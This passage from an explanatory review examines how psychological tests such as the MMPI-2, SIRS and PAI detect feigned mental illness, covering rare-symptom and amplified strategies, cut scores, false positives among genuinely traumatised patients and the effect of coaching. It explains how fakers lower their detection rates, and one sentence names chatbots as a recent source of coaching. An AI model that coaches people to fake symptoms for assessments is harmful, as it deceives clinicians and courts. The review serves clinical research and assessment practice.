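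Answering "true" to everything has a similar effect. According to Rogers and colleagues, "true" is the suspicious answer to 92.5% of the Fb items and 66.7% of the Fp items. Someone who did this would therefore score 37 out of 40 on Fb and 18 out of 27 on Fp, far above the usual cut scores.

A few careless patients can noticeably raise a scale's false positive rate, even when patients rarely endorse any of its items. Suppose 2 of every 100 patients in the ten-item example answer at random, with a 50% chance of saying yes to each item. The average endorsement rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%, which is still within the usual limit. But each careless patient has about a 95% chance of reaching the cut of three, so the overall false positive rate rises from 1.2% to 3.0%. A developer who checked the items only one at a time would miss this increase.

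Psychologists can check for careless answers separately. The MMPI-2's VRIN scale consists of pairs of items that a person can answer in contradictory ways. Many contradictions suggest that the person did not read or follow the items. The TRIN scale includes pairs for which answering "true" to both is a contradiction, so it helps identify people who agree with everything. If both scales look normal, carelessness is a poor explanation for a high F or Fp score. A person who consistently misunderstands a word could still pass these checks.

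Culture can also change which answers are rare. Among Hispanic or Latino patients, 43.3% endorsed the Fp-r item that 23.7% of the 438 inpatients endorsed. On the PAI, about 6% to 9% of genuine patients score above T 92 on NIM, but about 21% of inpatients from ethnic minorities do, according to Rogers's figures. Neither result establishes the cause, which might be language, differences in illness or the meaning of particular items. For example, agreeing with the invented item "My dead grandmother gives me advice" might suggest a hallucination in one community and an ordinary part of mourning or religious life in another.

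Some genuine disorders produce answers that are rare among patients in general. Rogers cites a 2006 study by Brand and colleagues of 20 patients with dissociative identity disorder, in which a person experiences two or more separate identities. About a third scored in the probable feigning range on at least three scales of the SIRS, enough to meet its basic rule for feigning. The SIRS also has amplified scales, so rare symptoms may not account for all of those results. To reduce false positives among unusual patients, Rogers added a score to the SIRS-2 based on other questions that genuine patients almost never answer yes to.

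Another remedy is to collect endorsement rates from people with the disorder being assessed. *The Infrequency-Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Scale (Fptsd)* describes a scale of MMPI-2 items that were endorsed by few of 940 male combat veterans seeking treatment at clinics for post-traumatic stress disorder. In a check that included another 323 veterans with the diagnosis, the scale separated simulated from genuine cases better than F, Fb or Fp. But the result may not extend to women or civilians, and developers would struggle to find 940 patients with a much less common disorder.

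### Fakers who avoid rare symptoms

A cautious faker can say no to anything that sounds strange. They need only suspect that an odd question might be a trap, and do not need to know how often genuine patients say yes to it.

If half of the fakers in the ten-item example declined every rare item, the share reaching the cut of three would fall from 83% to 42%. The false positive rate would not change, so a high score would still be strong evidence of feigning. But a low score would become only weak evidence of honesty. In the original example, a faker is about one-sixth as likely as a patient to score below three. With the cautious fakers included, a faker is about three-fifths as likely to do so.

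Some fakers try to avoid detection by disclosing little in the interview, and end up denying more than genuine patients normally do. To identify them, the SIRS-2 examiner adds up the scores on four supplementary scales for anyone with no main scale in the feigning range. Rogers calls a very low total "too good to be true" and treats it as a reason for further evaluation, not as proof of honesty. A more skilful faker would deny the strange symptoms and admit to ordinary problems, but would then have to judge how many to report and how severe to make them.

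## How do tests use answers that are too many or too severe?

Few people know how many symptoms a typical patient has or how severe they usually are, and someone who wants to seem ill may assume that claiming more is safer. Amplified strategies rely on that mistake to detect feigning.

### Too many symptoms

Genuine disorders cause some symptoms and not others. A faker who doesn't know which symptoms belong together may say yes to most of those the examiner asks about, which is called indiscriminate symptom endorsement. Rogers sums up this approach as "More is better." In the SIRS interview, the examiner asks about a long list of specific problems, some blatant and some subtle, and the selectivity scale counts how many the person claims to have.

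The strategy works only on a test that covers many kinds of disorder. Rogers warns in his slides against using the Beck Depression Inventory, a short questionnaire about depression alone ("Not the BDI!"). In an invented example, a test lists 50 symptoms, ten from each of five disorders. A severely depressed patient reports nine of the ten depressive symptoms and two from each of the other disorders, 17 in all. A faker who says yes to seven out of ten in every group reports 35, about twice as many. But on the depression items alone, the patient scores 9 and the faker 7, so the patient would look more suspicious.

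The MMPI-2 covers enough disorders for this strategy, but nobody had rigorously tested the strategy on it when Rogers and colleagues reviewed its validity scales in 2003. One possible measure is a person's average score on the clinical scales, because someone who endorses everything will score high for many disorders at once. In a 1996 study by Wetter and Deitsch, students faking post-traumatic stress disorder had an average profile of about T 85, and of T 81 when they retook the test.

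### Too severe

Fakers may also overstate how bad each symptom is. Walczyk and colleagues say malingerers are more likely than even severely impaired patients to call many symptoms "unbearable" or "extreme". The SIRS severity scale counts such claims.

This strategy also needs a wide range of symptoms, because a patient with one devastating disorder may honestly call everything about it unbearable. Patients less often find headaches, voices, forgetfulness and stomach trouble all unbearable at the same time.

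A true-or-false questionnaire cannot record how bad a symptom is, so psychologists using the MMPI-2 instead count how many of 107 serious symptoms, called "critical items", a respondent endorses. Lachar and Wrobel published the list in 1979, after clinical psychologists had nominated the items as signs of trouble in 14 areas. The idea is that some malingerers ignore how disabling a symptom would be, and so endorse more critical items than patients do. According to Rogers, patients between the 15th and 85th percentiles endorse 17 to 65 of them, and a count above 90 indicates probable feigning.

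This test measures severity by counting the serious symptoms a respondent reports, which makes severity hard to separate from indiscriminate endorsement. Rogers and colleagues describe the Lachar-Wrobel items as a measure of severity in one part of their paper and of selectivity in another.

### Too obvious

Most people would recognise hearing voices as a sign of serious mental disorder. Fewer would think of waking too early, which is common in depression but looks like an everyday problem. Someone who fakes from general knowledge tends to claim the obvious symptoms and overlook the subtle ones.

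The MMPI-2's Obvious-Subtle index uses subscales that Wiener and Harmon created in the 1940s by judging which items were obvious and which were subtle. The psychologist converts the subscale scores to T scores and takes the difference between the obvious and subtle scores in each of five pairs. The index is the sum of these five differences, so it can exceed 200.

Converting raw scores to T scores can turn a small difference between obvious and subtle items into a large one. Rogers and colleagues note that many simulators endorse only slightly more obvious items than subtle ones. But the general population endorses obvious items less often, so endorsing the same number of each produces a higher T score for the obvious items. Suppose healthy people endorse an average of 3 obvious items, with a standard deviation of 2, and 9 subtle items, with a standard deviation of 3. A faker who endorses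 11 obvious and 9 subtle items gets T scores of 90 and 50, so a difference of two answers becomes a difference of 40 points.

On the SIRS, high scores for both blatant and subtle symptoms count as evidence of feigning, and the faking students in the Chinese study scored well above patients on both. Rogers and colleagues found that most of the MMPI-2 index's ability to separate the groups comes from the obvious items, and they cite work by Bagby, Nicholson and Buis that supports using only those items. Fakers seem to stand out more because they claim too many obvious symptoms than because they neglect subtle ones. Good subtle items are also hard to write, because each must be relevant to a disorder yet appear unrelated to it.

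### Too close to the popular picture

In 1954 the psychologist Harrison Gough published a study of common misperceptions about neurosis, the term then used for conditions such as chronic anxiety. He identified MMPI items that people wrongly associated with neurosis, and found that both professionals and laypeople made these mistakes. The items cover bodily complaints, low mood, unhappiness about childhood, sexual conflicts and bizarre ideas. They became the Dissimulation scale (Ds), which has 58 items on the MMPI-2.

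Gough chose the items for the Ds scale by comparing feigned with honest answers, so the scale is based on observed differences and not only on a theory about what people believe. The score is the number of items endorsed, and a faker who shares the popular picture of a disturbed person endorses many of them. Psychologists have since used the scale to detect feigning of many disorders besides neurosis.

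The cut scores for Ds are unusually consistent. The table compares them with those for the other two MMPI-2 measures, using the figures that Rogers and colleagues collected. The last column comes from a data set of more than 50,000 patients.

| Measure | Items | Score | Best cut scores in individual studies | Score that about 2% of patients exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lachar-Wrobel critical items | 107 | Number endorsed | 57 to 90 | 73 |
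| Obvious-Subtle index | 253 | Total difference in T scores | 90 to 221 | 240 |
| Gough's Ds | 58 | Number endorsed | 35 in six of seven studies | 35 |

Ds shares a weakness with several rare-symptom scales. Answering "true" adds to the score on nearly 83% of its items, so a person who answered "true" to everything would score 48.

Other tests use stereotypes. The Psychological Screening Inventory has a scale of erroneous psychiatric stereotypes, and in 1991 Lees-Haley and colleagues developed the Fake Bad Scale of the MMPI-2 for personal injury claims. Rogers and colleagues found that, in general, the Fake Bad Scale hardly separated feigners from patients, and they attributed this to its narrow focus. But in the 2008 study of feigned pain by Bianchini and colleagues, it separated the groups better than F, Fb or Fp. People evidently have different mistaken ideas about different conditions,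 so a scale built on mistaken ideas about one condition may not work for another.

### Claims that the examiner can check

The last amplified strategy compares what people say about their symptoms with how they behave. Someone faking may claim a problem that ought to be visible, such as restlessness or slurred speech, but not act it out for the whole interview. On the SIRS, the examiner asks about such problems and scores the mismatches. The M-FAST has three items of this kind. The strategy cannot work in a questionnaire that people fill in alone.

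Comparing reported symptoms with observed ones works only for symptoms that an observer could expect to see during the interview. Voices come and go, so an hour without any sign of them doesn't contradict a person's report of hearing them. Honest people can also describe themselves inaccurately. Rogers gives average scores on this SIRS scale of about 2 for people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or cognitive problems, compared with less than 1 on the scale of rare symptoms. Although researchers disagree about which group the strategy belongs to, these averages show that mismatches can be more common than they were among the Wisconsin patients.

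### When genuine illness looks like exaggeration

The main objection to amplified strategies is that some people really do have many severe symptoms. An invented severity scale shows how large the problem can be. On average, patients call 6 symptoms unbearable, with a standard deviation of 4, and the cut score is 14. That is two standard deviations above their average:

z = (14 − 6) / 4 = 2

If the scores follow a bell-shaped curve, about 2% of patients will reach the cut. Suppose the psychologist works instead in a clinic for more distressed patients, who call 10 symptoms unbearable on average, with the same standard deviation. The cut is then one standard deviation above their average, so about 16% of them will reach it. These patients are as honest as the first group, but the test is seven times as likely to wrongly flag them as feigning.

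Some genuine patients have many severe symptoms. Rogers tested the SIRS-2 on a hospital trauma unit where, he reports, 65% of the patients had severe depressive symptoms, 80% had suicidal thoughts, and the average patient had 13 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Their symptoms were varied as well as severe, so a test that covers a wide range of disorders protects them less from being misclassified as feigning than it protects someone with depression alone.

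The original SIRS is particularly prone to this problem. Its basic rule classifies a person as feigning if at least three of the eight main scales fall in the probable range, or one in the definite range. The blatant, subtle, selectivity and severity scales share answers, so if an honest patient reports hearing voices and calls them unbearable, that one symptom may count toward three scales. Someone with enough severe symptoms could in principle be classified as feigning without giving a single unlikely answer.

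Several studies have found high false positive rates among traumatised patients. Brand, Dalenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Trauma-Related Dissociation Is No Fantasy*, report that Rogers found the SIRS misclassified 31% of patients with severe trauma histories. They also give results from their group's studies of dissociative identity disorder, in which patients answered the tests honestly and other people faked the disorder.

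| Test | Genuine patients | False positive rate | Fakers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS | 20 | 35% | 49% |
| SIRS Trauma Index alone | 49 | 20% | 86% |
| SIRS-2, with or without the Trauma Index | 49 | 0–8% | 56–86% |
| MMPI-2 Fp scale | 53 | 15% | 79% |

The first row comes from the 2006 study in the previous section. A verdict of feigning was only 1.4 times as likely for a faker as for a patient (49% versus 35%), which makes it almost worthless as evidence. The fakers' average scores were significantly higher than the patients' on just 4 of the test's 13 scales. But the study misclassified 7 of only 20 patients, a sample so small that the true misclassification rate for patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

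The SIRS percentages are for the test's overall result, not for each scale. The result for Fp suggests that amplified scales are not the only problem. Brand, Chasson and colleagues (2016) also note in *MMPI-2 Item Endorsements in Dissociative Identity Disorder vs. Simulators* that patients with dissociative identity disorder have raised scores on F, Fb and Fp, although Fp distinguishes them from simulators best. People with severe dissociation may have experiences that are rare among other patients as well as many common ones.

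Researchers also dispute whether all the patients counted as false positives were genuine. Treatment teams had diagnosed most of the patients in these studies, and a patient who exaggerated to the team would have entered the study as genuine. Merckelbach and Patihis accused Brand and colleagues of treating a failed validity test as support for a dissociative patient's claims. Brand and colleagues deny this and recommend using several sources of evidence instead of a single measure. The danger Merckelbach and Patihis describe is real, because if severe illness can explain any high score, the test cannot be used to detect feigning in that group. But a high score does not prove feigning either when a third of the patients may get one while answering honestly. Rogers and colleagues faced a similar problem with post-traumatic stress disorder, where they could not tell from their data whether the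 disorder itself raised scores or some of the patients were feigning.

### Raising the cut score

The simplest remedy is to raise the cut score. Suppose fakers in the invented example call an average of 18 symptoms unbearable, with a standard deviation of 4.

| Cut score | Ordinary patients who reach it | More distressed patients who reach it | Fakers who reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
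| 18 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

The higher cut protects the distressed patients, but half of the fakers now escape.

Rogers and colleagues similarly used real scores to find the cut that only about 2% of presumably genuine patients exceed. Some of those patients were probably undetected malingerers, which would push the cut up and make it even safer for honest people. For the Obvious-Subtle index, this method gives a cut of 256, compared with an average of 156 in studies that looked for the best cut. If scores follow a bell curve with the means and standard deviations they report, raising the cut from 156 to 256 would reduce false positives from about 18% to 2%, but also reduce the share of feigners detected from about 73% to 23%. The same standard reduces detection less with Ds, which would still detect about 41% of feigners, because honest patients' scores on it vary less.

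### Separate norms

A psychologist can instead compare a respondent with patients who have the same disorder. Rogers and colleagues suggest a slightly higher Ds cutoff for people who present with psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They advise against using the Obvious-Subtle index for anyone with a history of PTSD, because genuine patients average 182 on it, close to the feigners' average of 201.

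Separate norms for a diagnosis are safest when medical records or other independent evidence support it, because the diagnosis is often what the person is suspected of faking. If everyone who claims post-traumatic stress disorder gets the more lenient cutoff, people faking the disorder get it too.

A diagnosis is also only a rough guide to how many symptoms someone has. Rogers gives an average SIRS selectivity score of 9.0 for people with depression and 7.1 for those with post-traumatic stress disorder. That difference is small compared with the variation between individuals, which has a standard deviation of 6.6 in the SIRS-2's reliability data. Many patients do not fit a single set of norms. Rogers describes the typical case as having at least two major disorders, plus substance abuse and a personality disorder.

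### Combining strategies

A third remedy is to require unlikely answers as well as amplified ones. Suppose the severity cut stays at 14, and the distressed patients and fakers also take the ten-item rare-symptom scale from the previous section. Even if the distressed patients endorse each rare item 10% of the time, twice the usual rate, only 7% of them will reach that scale's cut of three. If the two results are independent within each group, about 1% of the distressed patients and 70% of the fakers will reach both cuts. Raising the severity cut to 18 instead would misclassify more of the distressed patients and catch fewer of the fakers.

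The SIRS-2 works partly in this way. When someone meets the basic rule for feigning, the examiner also checks the added score for answers that genuine patients almost never give. When only one or two scales are in the probable range, Rogers has the examiner add up the scales for rare symptoms, symptom combinations, improbable symptoms and blatant symptoms, but not those for selectivity and severity.

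The Trauma Index applies the idea to severely traumatised patients. Rogers built it from three SIRS scales on which these patients did not score high, and in that research it lowered the false positive rate to about 9%. The later rate among patients with dissociative identity disorder was higher, at 20%. Those patients may have been harder to classify, but an index also tends to perform best on the people whose scores were used to build it.

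Brand, Tursich and Tzall found in *Utility of the SIRS-2 in Distinguishing Genuine From Simulated Dissociative Identity Disorder* that the SIRS-2 was better at not classifying genuine patients as feigning, but missed more feigners than the Trauma Index or the original SIRS. The Trauma Index, alone or combined with the original SIRS rules, best balanced these two kinds of error.

Combining scales helps less when they misclassify the same people, as MMPI-2 scales often do. In a data set of 50,966 patients that Rogers and colleagues cite, the Lachar-Wrobel items, the Obvious-Subtle index and Ds each had a correlation with F of between 0.81 and 0.84. A patient whose illness raises one of these scores will probably have high scores on the others too, so four high scores may provide little more evidence of feigning than one.

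## Which strategy works better when the person faking is unprepared?

Both kinds of scale separate unprepared fakers from genuine patients well on average. Neither is clearly better on the MMPI-2, where researchers can compare the two strategies on the same people. Rare-symptom scales work best when researchers compare fakers with patients instead of healthy people, but Ds, an amplified-presentation scale, seems to work at least as well when the patients have post-traumatic stress disorder.

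### The 2003 meta-analysis

Rogers and colleagues searched for studies published between 1989, when the MMPI-2 appeared, and September 2002. They report 65 feigning studies in their abstract but 62 in their results section, plus the 11 studies of diagnosed patients. Eighteen of the 62 used only a differential prevalence design, in which researchers compare people who have more reason to fake, such as litigants, with people who have less. That design does not establish who is faking, so the effect sizes for feigning come from the other 44.

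The researchers calculated Cohen's d for each scale in each study and averaged the results across studies, keeping comparisons with healthy people separate from comparisons with patients.

| Scale | Strategy | Fakers and healthy people | Fakers and patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Quasi-rare symptoms | 4.05 | 2.21 |
| Fb | Quasi-rare symptoms | 3.46 | 1.62 |
| Fp | Rare symptoms (unlikely) | 2.24 | 1.90 |
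| Obvious items alone | Obvious symptoms (amplified) | 3.57 | 2.03 |
| Ds | Erroneous stereotypes (amplified) | 2.95 | 1.62 |
| Obvious-Subtle index | Obvious symptoms (amplified) | 2.70 | 1.51 |
| Lachar-Wrobel items | Symptom severity (amplified) | 1.99 | 1.27 |

Fp ranks sixth of the seven scales when feigners are compared with healthy people, but third when they are compared with patients, because its effect size falls by only 15% while the others fall by 36% to 53%. Much of what the other scales detect in the first comparison is the difference between sick and healthy people. The percentages are approximate because the two columns draw on different sets of studies.

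The choice of comparison group can also matter when all the honest respondents are healthy. *Estimating the Efficacy of the Gough's F–K Index to Detect Simulation*, by Pouso, Miranda and colleagues, pooled 54 studies in 2025. The index subtracts K, a measure of denying problems, from F. Its effect size was 3.67 when they compared fakers with each study's own control group, and 2.43 when they used a combined group meant to represent the general population. They consider the larger figure an overestimate. Rogers and colleagues had found an effect size of 1.98 when they compared fakers with patients.

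Among the scales that clearly belong to one group or the other, Fp has a larger effect size than any amplified scale except the obvious items, whose figure comes mainly from a few studies by two research teams. Fp's lead over Ds is also uncertain. The abstract of the 2003 paper gives 2.02 for Fp, not 1.90, and Rogers repeats 2.02 in his slides but lists 2.08 for Ds, which puts the amplified scale slightly ahead.

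The pooled studies also included some fakers who were prepared. A 2002 study by Bagby and colleagues used both coached and uncoached fakers, and a 1997 study examined whether clinical training helps people feign schizophrenia. Fakers with no preparation might produce somewhat larger effects.

### How patients with different disorders score

The effect size for F varied widely around its average. The lowest, 0.03, came from a 2001 study by Berry and colleagues in which some outpatients faked post-traumatic stress disorder and others answered honestly. The highest, 4.42, came from a study by Timbrook and colleagues that compared students faking mental illness in general with psychiatric inpatients. When Rogers and colleagues compared people faking a particular disorder with patients who had it, the average effect size for F was 3.00 for schizophrenia and 1.18 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

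Patients' own scores help to explain this. The table gives average T scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Group | F | Fp |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment | 62 (17) | 50 (8) |
| Depression | 72 (22) | 60 (17) |
| Schizophrenia | 80 (23) | 67 (20) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 86 (22) | 69 (21) |
| All fakers | 108 (24) | 86 (25) |

Patients in every group score 12 to 17 points lower on Fp than on F. Rogers and colleagues count this in favour of Fp, since an honest patient is less likely to get an alarming score on it. But fakers also score 22 points lower on Fp, and the gap between fakers and patients with post-traumatic stress disorder is slightly wider on F (22 points) than on Fp (17).

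Ds gives a similar gap with less spread. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder average 68 and fakers 87, with a standard deviation of about 15 in each group. Dividing each gap by the typical standard deviation gives about 1.3 for Ds, 1.0 for F and 0.7 for Fp. For schizophrenia, the results are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9. These figures combine people from different studies, including fakers who were feigning other disorders, so they are weaker evidence than comparisons within a study. Still, they don't support the idea that a rare-symptom scale is always the best choice for very ill patients.

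The Obvious-Subtle index does worst at separating fakers from patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. These patients average 182 (standard deviation 72) and fakers average 201 (standard deviation 74), a difference of only a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen faker would outscore a randomly chosen patient about 57% of the time, which is little better than chance. The index separates fakers from patients with schizophrenia well, because those patients average only 59.

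Rogers and colleagues report an effect size of 3.04 on this index between different groups of genuine patients, twice the effect size between fakers and patients. That number is less alarming than it looks because it matches the result of a single 1992 study by Lees-Haley of 55 litigants with post-traumatic stress disorder and 64 with other injury claims. All had money at stake, and some may have been exaggerating.

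### Why the largest effect size does not make the best scale

A psychologist also needs a cut score that holds from one study to the next. Published cut scores for F range from 8 to 30 items, or from about 60 to above 120 in T scores. A person with a T score of 90 would therefore be classified as faking in one study and fall well within the honest range in another.

The cuts for Fp ranged only from more than 4 items to more than 9, and on average they classified 84% of people correctly, compared with 86% for F. The cuts for F may have varied more partly because they came from 29 studies, compared with 12 for Fp, and a larger collection tends to include more extreme values. But the right cut for F also depends heavily on how ill a study's honest patients are, since illness raises F scores.

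The accuracy figures for all the scales are probably too high, because the researchers usually chose the cutoff score that worked best on their own participants.

The following table uses the scores by diagnosis to estimate the effect of fixed cuts. These are the strict cuts that Rogers and colleagues set so that about 2% of all their genuine patients would exceed them. The percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation, particularly for Fp, because most patients endorse few of its items.

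| Scale | Cut | Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder above it | Fakers above it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | T 105 | 19% | 55% | 3 |
| Fp | T 98 | 8% | 32% | 4 |
| Ds | T 91 | 6% | 41% | 7 |
| Obvious-Subtle index | 256 | 15% | 23% | 1.5 |

F catches the most fakers but misclassifies about one in five of these patients as faking. Raising its cutoff to about T 116 would lower its false positive rate to 8%, the same as Fp's, and F would then catch about 37% of fakers. So F can match Fp, but only with a separate cutoff for the disorder.

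Rogers and colleagues recommend Fp as the main MMPI-2 scale for feigning and Ds as a second scale when feigning is suspected. They suggest that an Fp cutoff of more than 9 items would misclassify 3.9% of men and 1.8% of women with post-traumatic stress disorder. They advise against routine use of Fb, which relies on the same idea as F but has a smaller effect size and more false positives. This may be because patients' attention flags towards the end of a long questionnaire, where the Fb items appear.

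Preferring Fp to F is reasonable, but the evidence for preferring it to Ds is thinner. Fp has the larger effect size within studies, but Ds appears to misclassify fewer of the most difficult patients. However, fewer studies have tested Ds, and the near-perfect agreement on its cutoff score of 35 may partly reflect researchers adopting a number already in use.

### Later versions of the questionnaire

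Sharf, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of the MMPI-2-RF in Detecting Feigned Mental Disorders*, pooled 30 studies of the restructured form. Genuine patients with major depression or a somatoform disorder (distressing bodily symptoms without an adequate medical explanation) averaged above T 80 on F-r. In the somatoform group, T 115 was one standard deviation above the average, so about 16% of those patients would score higher if the scores followed a bell curve. Sharf and colleagues suggest that keeping false positives low would require a cutoff of T 120.

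They call Fp-r, by contrast, a true rare-symptoms scale and describe it as highly effective, with effect sizes above 0.90. That figure is a lower limit across several comparisons, so some effects may be much larger. But by the conventions Rogers uses for feigning research, an effect size from 0.75 to 1.25 is only moderate. The result supports Fp-r as the safer scale for these patients without showing that it separates every group of fakers widely.

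A larger review by Aparcero, Picard and colleagues (2022) covered 109 studies of the MMPI-2 and 41 of the MMPI-2-RF. F on the MMPI-2 and Fp-r on the MMPI-2-RF had the largest effect sizes for feigned psychiatric symptoms. Most scales did slightly better on the MMPI-2, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the reviewers accounted for study design and the type of symptoms feigned.

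Neither review shows whether unlikely or amplified scales work better, because F is hard to place in either group. A known-groups study by Rogers and three co-workers compares the two types more directly. They used the SIRS-2 to identify 32 probable feigners of mental disorder among disability claimants, and compared them with 345 probably genuine claimants and with the genuine claimants who had particular disorders. Ds-rf is a version of Ds for the restructured form.

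| Scale | Against all genuine claimants | Against those with depression | Against those with post-traumatic stress disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-r (quasi-rare) | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| Fp-r (unlikely) | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| Ds-rf (amplified) | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.40 |

The unlikely scale, Fp-r, performed clearly better than the amplified scale overall but slightly worse for post-traumatic stress disorder, much as the older MMPI-2 averages would suggest. Sorting claimants with the SIRS-2 may also have favoured Fp-r, because the SIRS-2 relies heavily on unlikely answers. Claimants who exaggerated only ordinary complaints were therefore more likely to be classed as genuine.

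In this study, an Fp-r cut of T 90 misclassified only about 1% of genuine claimants but caught just 22% of feigners. An F-r cut of T 130 misclassified 2% and caught 56%. Among the criminal defendants Sellbom and colleagues studied, a higher Fp-r cut of T 110 caught 67% of feigners. People trying to appear too ill to stand trial may claim stranger symptoms than people seeking disability payments, so a cut that suits one setting can be far too high for another.

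Research on the MMPI-3 has not yet shown which strategy works better against unprepared fakers. *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025) reports that the scales detected faking effectively, but the participants were not patients. In *Evaluating the performance of the MMPI-3 over-reporting scales*, researchers assigned 310 college students to a control group or to fake post-traumatic stress disorder, a mild brain injury, or both. Effect sizes ranged from 1.12 to 2.47, and the scales produced few false positives but missed many fakers. The honest respondents were again students, and the fakers had a description of the disorder in front of them throughout, so they were not unprepared.

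### A comparison within the SIRS

The SIRS has four scales in each group, which makes it a better place than the MMPI-2 to compare the two strategies within one test. The Chinese study of inpatients and faking students gives the average scores. Rogers's slides give the standard deviations from the SIRS-2 reliability data. Dividing the difference between the students and the inpatients by those standard deviations produces rough effect sizes:

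- For the unlikely scales, they are 3.0 for improbable symptoms, 2.5 for rare symptoms, 2.2 for symptom combinations and 2.2 for reported versus observed symptoms.
- For the amplified scales, they are 1.9 for blatant symptoms, 1.1 for selectivity, 0.8 for subtle symptoms and 0.6 for severity.

Every unlikely scale performs better than every amplified one. The calculation uses standard deviations from a different group of people, so the exact values are unreliable, but the difference between the two sets of scales is large. It is also consistent with Rogers's data, in which genuine patients with depression average less than 1 on rare symptoms, symptom combinations and improbable symptoms, but 9.5 on subtle symptoms. A faker can stand out much more on a scale where genuine patients score close to zero.

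The SIRS may also favour unlikely strategies because the interviewer asks bizarre questions one after another, and an unprepared person who has decided to look very ill may keep saying yes. On the MMPI-2, by contrast, the rare items are scattered among hundreds of ordinary ones.

### What the person is faking

Scales that detect unlikely presentations work best on people who fake severe disorders. Hawes and Boccaccini, in *Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory*, found an effect size of 1.48 for NIM, the inventory's rare-symptom scale, across 23 comparisons with uncoached fakers. According to Rogers's slides, NIM's effect size in simulation studies was 2.32 when people faked psychosis or incapacity and 1.25 when they faked a mood or anxiety disorder.

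The difference is even larger in the share of fakers caught. A NIM cutoff of T 92 detects 82% to 86% of people feigning severe mental disorders, but only 22% to 60% of those feigning specific disorders. Unlike someone faking depression, someone faking psychosis has to claim strange experiences and will often choose the wrong ones.

The disability study gives only weak support for the idea that amplified scales make up for this. They might help, since a person faking depression still has to decide how many ordinary complaints to report. In that study, Fp-r still distinguished feigners from genuine claimants with depression better than Ds-rf did, though the feigners were not necessarily faking depression.

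### Volunteers and real malingerers

Nearly all the fakers in the 2003 meta-analysis were volunteers told to fake, and many were students. The patients often differed from them in ways unrelated to faking. In a study of feigned post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, Elhai and colleagues compared 84 students, about two-thirds of them women, with 124 male outpatients. The students' average age was 30 and the outpatients' was 46. One of the few groups of real suspected feigners was a set of 24 forensic inpatients whom the SIRS had classified as probably feigning.

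Volunteers may also fake more heavily than real malingerers do. Rogers describes a study by Wygant and colleagues in which 32 medical patients pretended to have a disabling injury from military service. They averaged between T 85 and T 116 on four MMPI-2-RF validity scales. In the same research, real disability claimants who had failed two or three tests of faked cognitive impairment averaged only T 63 to T 93. The comparison is imperfect because those claimants may have been concentrating on failing memory tests, not on reporting symptoms. Rogers also doubts how realistic the simulation was, because the volunteers averaged 61 years old and were imagining injuries from active duty that must have ended years before.

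In *The MMPI-2-RF over-reporting scales in clinical practice*, Ingram, Parkman and colleagues excluded simulation studies and pooled only studies of real cases. Feigners' scores differed clearly from those of honest respondents, but their averages tended to fall below the recommended cutoffs, so those cutoffs would miss many feigners. Most of the cases were litigants and disability claimants, so the studies did not adequately test Fp-r. Ingram and colleagues also criticise the 2017 meta-analysis for mixing simulated with real cases and for using a statistical model that assumes a single true effect size across all studies. That assumption is hard to defend when the effect varies so much with the disorder and the setting.

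A simulation study cannot show how many people in a real setting are faking, or how hard they are trying. Rogers and colleagues found that patients with a lawsuit scored only 0.44 standard deviations higher on F than patients without one. If litigants who fake behave like the volunteers, whose effect size was 2.21, then about one litigant in five was faking (0.44/2.21 = 0.20). The same difference could arise if twice as many were faking half as strongly.

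## What happens when the person faking has been coached?

Learning about a disorder rarely helps people fake it undetected. Learning that a test checks for faking helps them more, but in most experiments the tests still detect most of them.

Disorder-based coaching means telling a person about the symptoms of the disorder they will fake. Detection-based coaching means telling them that the test checks for faking and how such checks generally work. Many researchers call these symptom coaching and test coaching, respectively. A warning not to overdo the symptoms is a weak form of detection-based coaching, because it tells people that someone will be checking but not how.

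Coaching also happens outside the laboratory. Jelicic, Ceunen and colleagues, in *Detecting coached feigning using the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM)*, cite 1990s publications suggesting that lawyers sometimes taught clients, before an assessment, how to feign brain injury. Boskovic, Akca and Giromini (2022), in *Symptom coaching and symptom validity tests*, add the internet and feedback from clinicians as sources of coaching, and cite research in which 8% to 26% of the websites examined posed a moderate to high threat to the validity of test scores. Chatbots may be a more recent source.

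### What each kind of coaching could change

A faker who studies a list of symptoms learns what patients report, but not what they almost never report or how many symptoms a typical patient has. Disorder-based coaching therefore does not correct the mistakes that both unlikely and amplified strategies rely on, and it may even give the faker more symptoms to claim.

Detection-based coaching gives fakers a reason to report fewer symptoms. In the invented ten-item scale of rare symptoms, fakers say yes to each item 40% of the time, and 83% of them reach the cut of three. If a warning halves that rate to 20%, only 32% reach it. In the invented list of 20 ordinary complaints, fakers say yes 80% of the time, and 80% of them reach the cut of 15. If they say yes 60% of the time, 13% reach it. Either kind of scale could lose most of its power to detect fakers who simply report fewer symptoms, even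 if they know nothing about individual items.

### Coaching and the MMPI-2

In the largest analysis of coaching, published in 2021, Aparcero and three co-workers pooled 99 studies of the MMPI-2 with 19,536 participants. Some studies compared fakers with patients, and others compared them with healthy people who answered honestly. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* gives the main results.

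Disorder-based coaching did not measurably change how well the validity scales worked. Detection-based coaching reduced the effect size of F by about 40%, to 1.19, and that of Fp by about 10%, to 1.29. These reductions imply effect sizes without this coaching of about 1.98 for F (1.19/0.6) and 1.43 for Fp (1.29/0.9).

A cut score set two standard deviations above the honest group's average shows what these losses could mean in practice. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 2% of honest respondents reach this cut. The share of fakers who reach it is

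Φ(g − 2)

where g is the effect size and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its average.

| Scale | Effect size without detection-based coaching | Effect size with it | Fakers caught without it | Fakers caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.98 | 1.19 | 49% | 21% |
| Fp | 1.43 | 1.29 | 28% | 24% |

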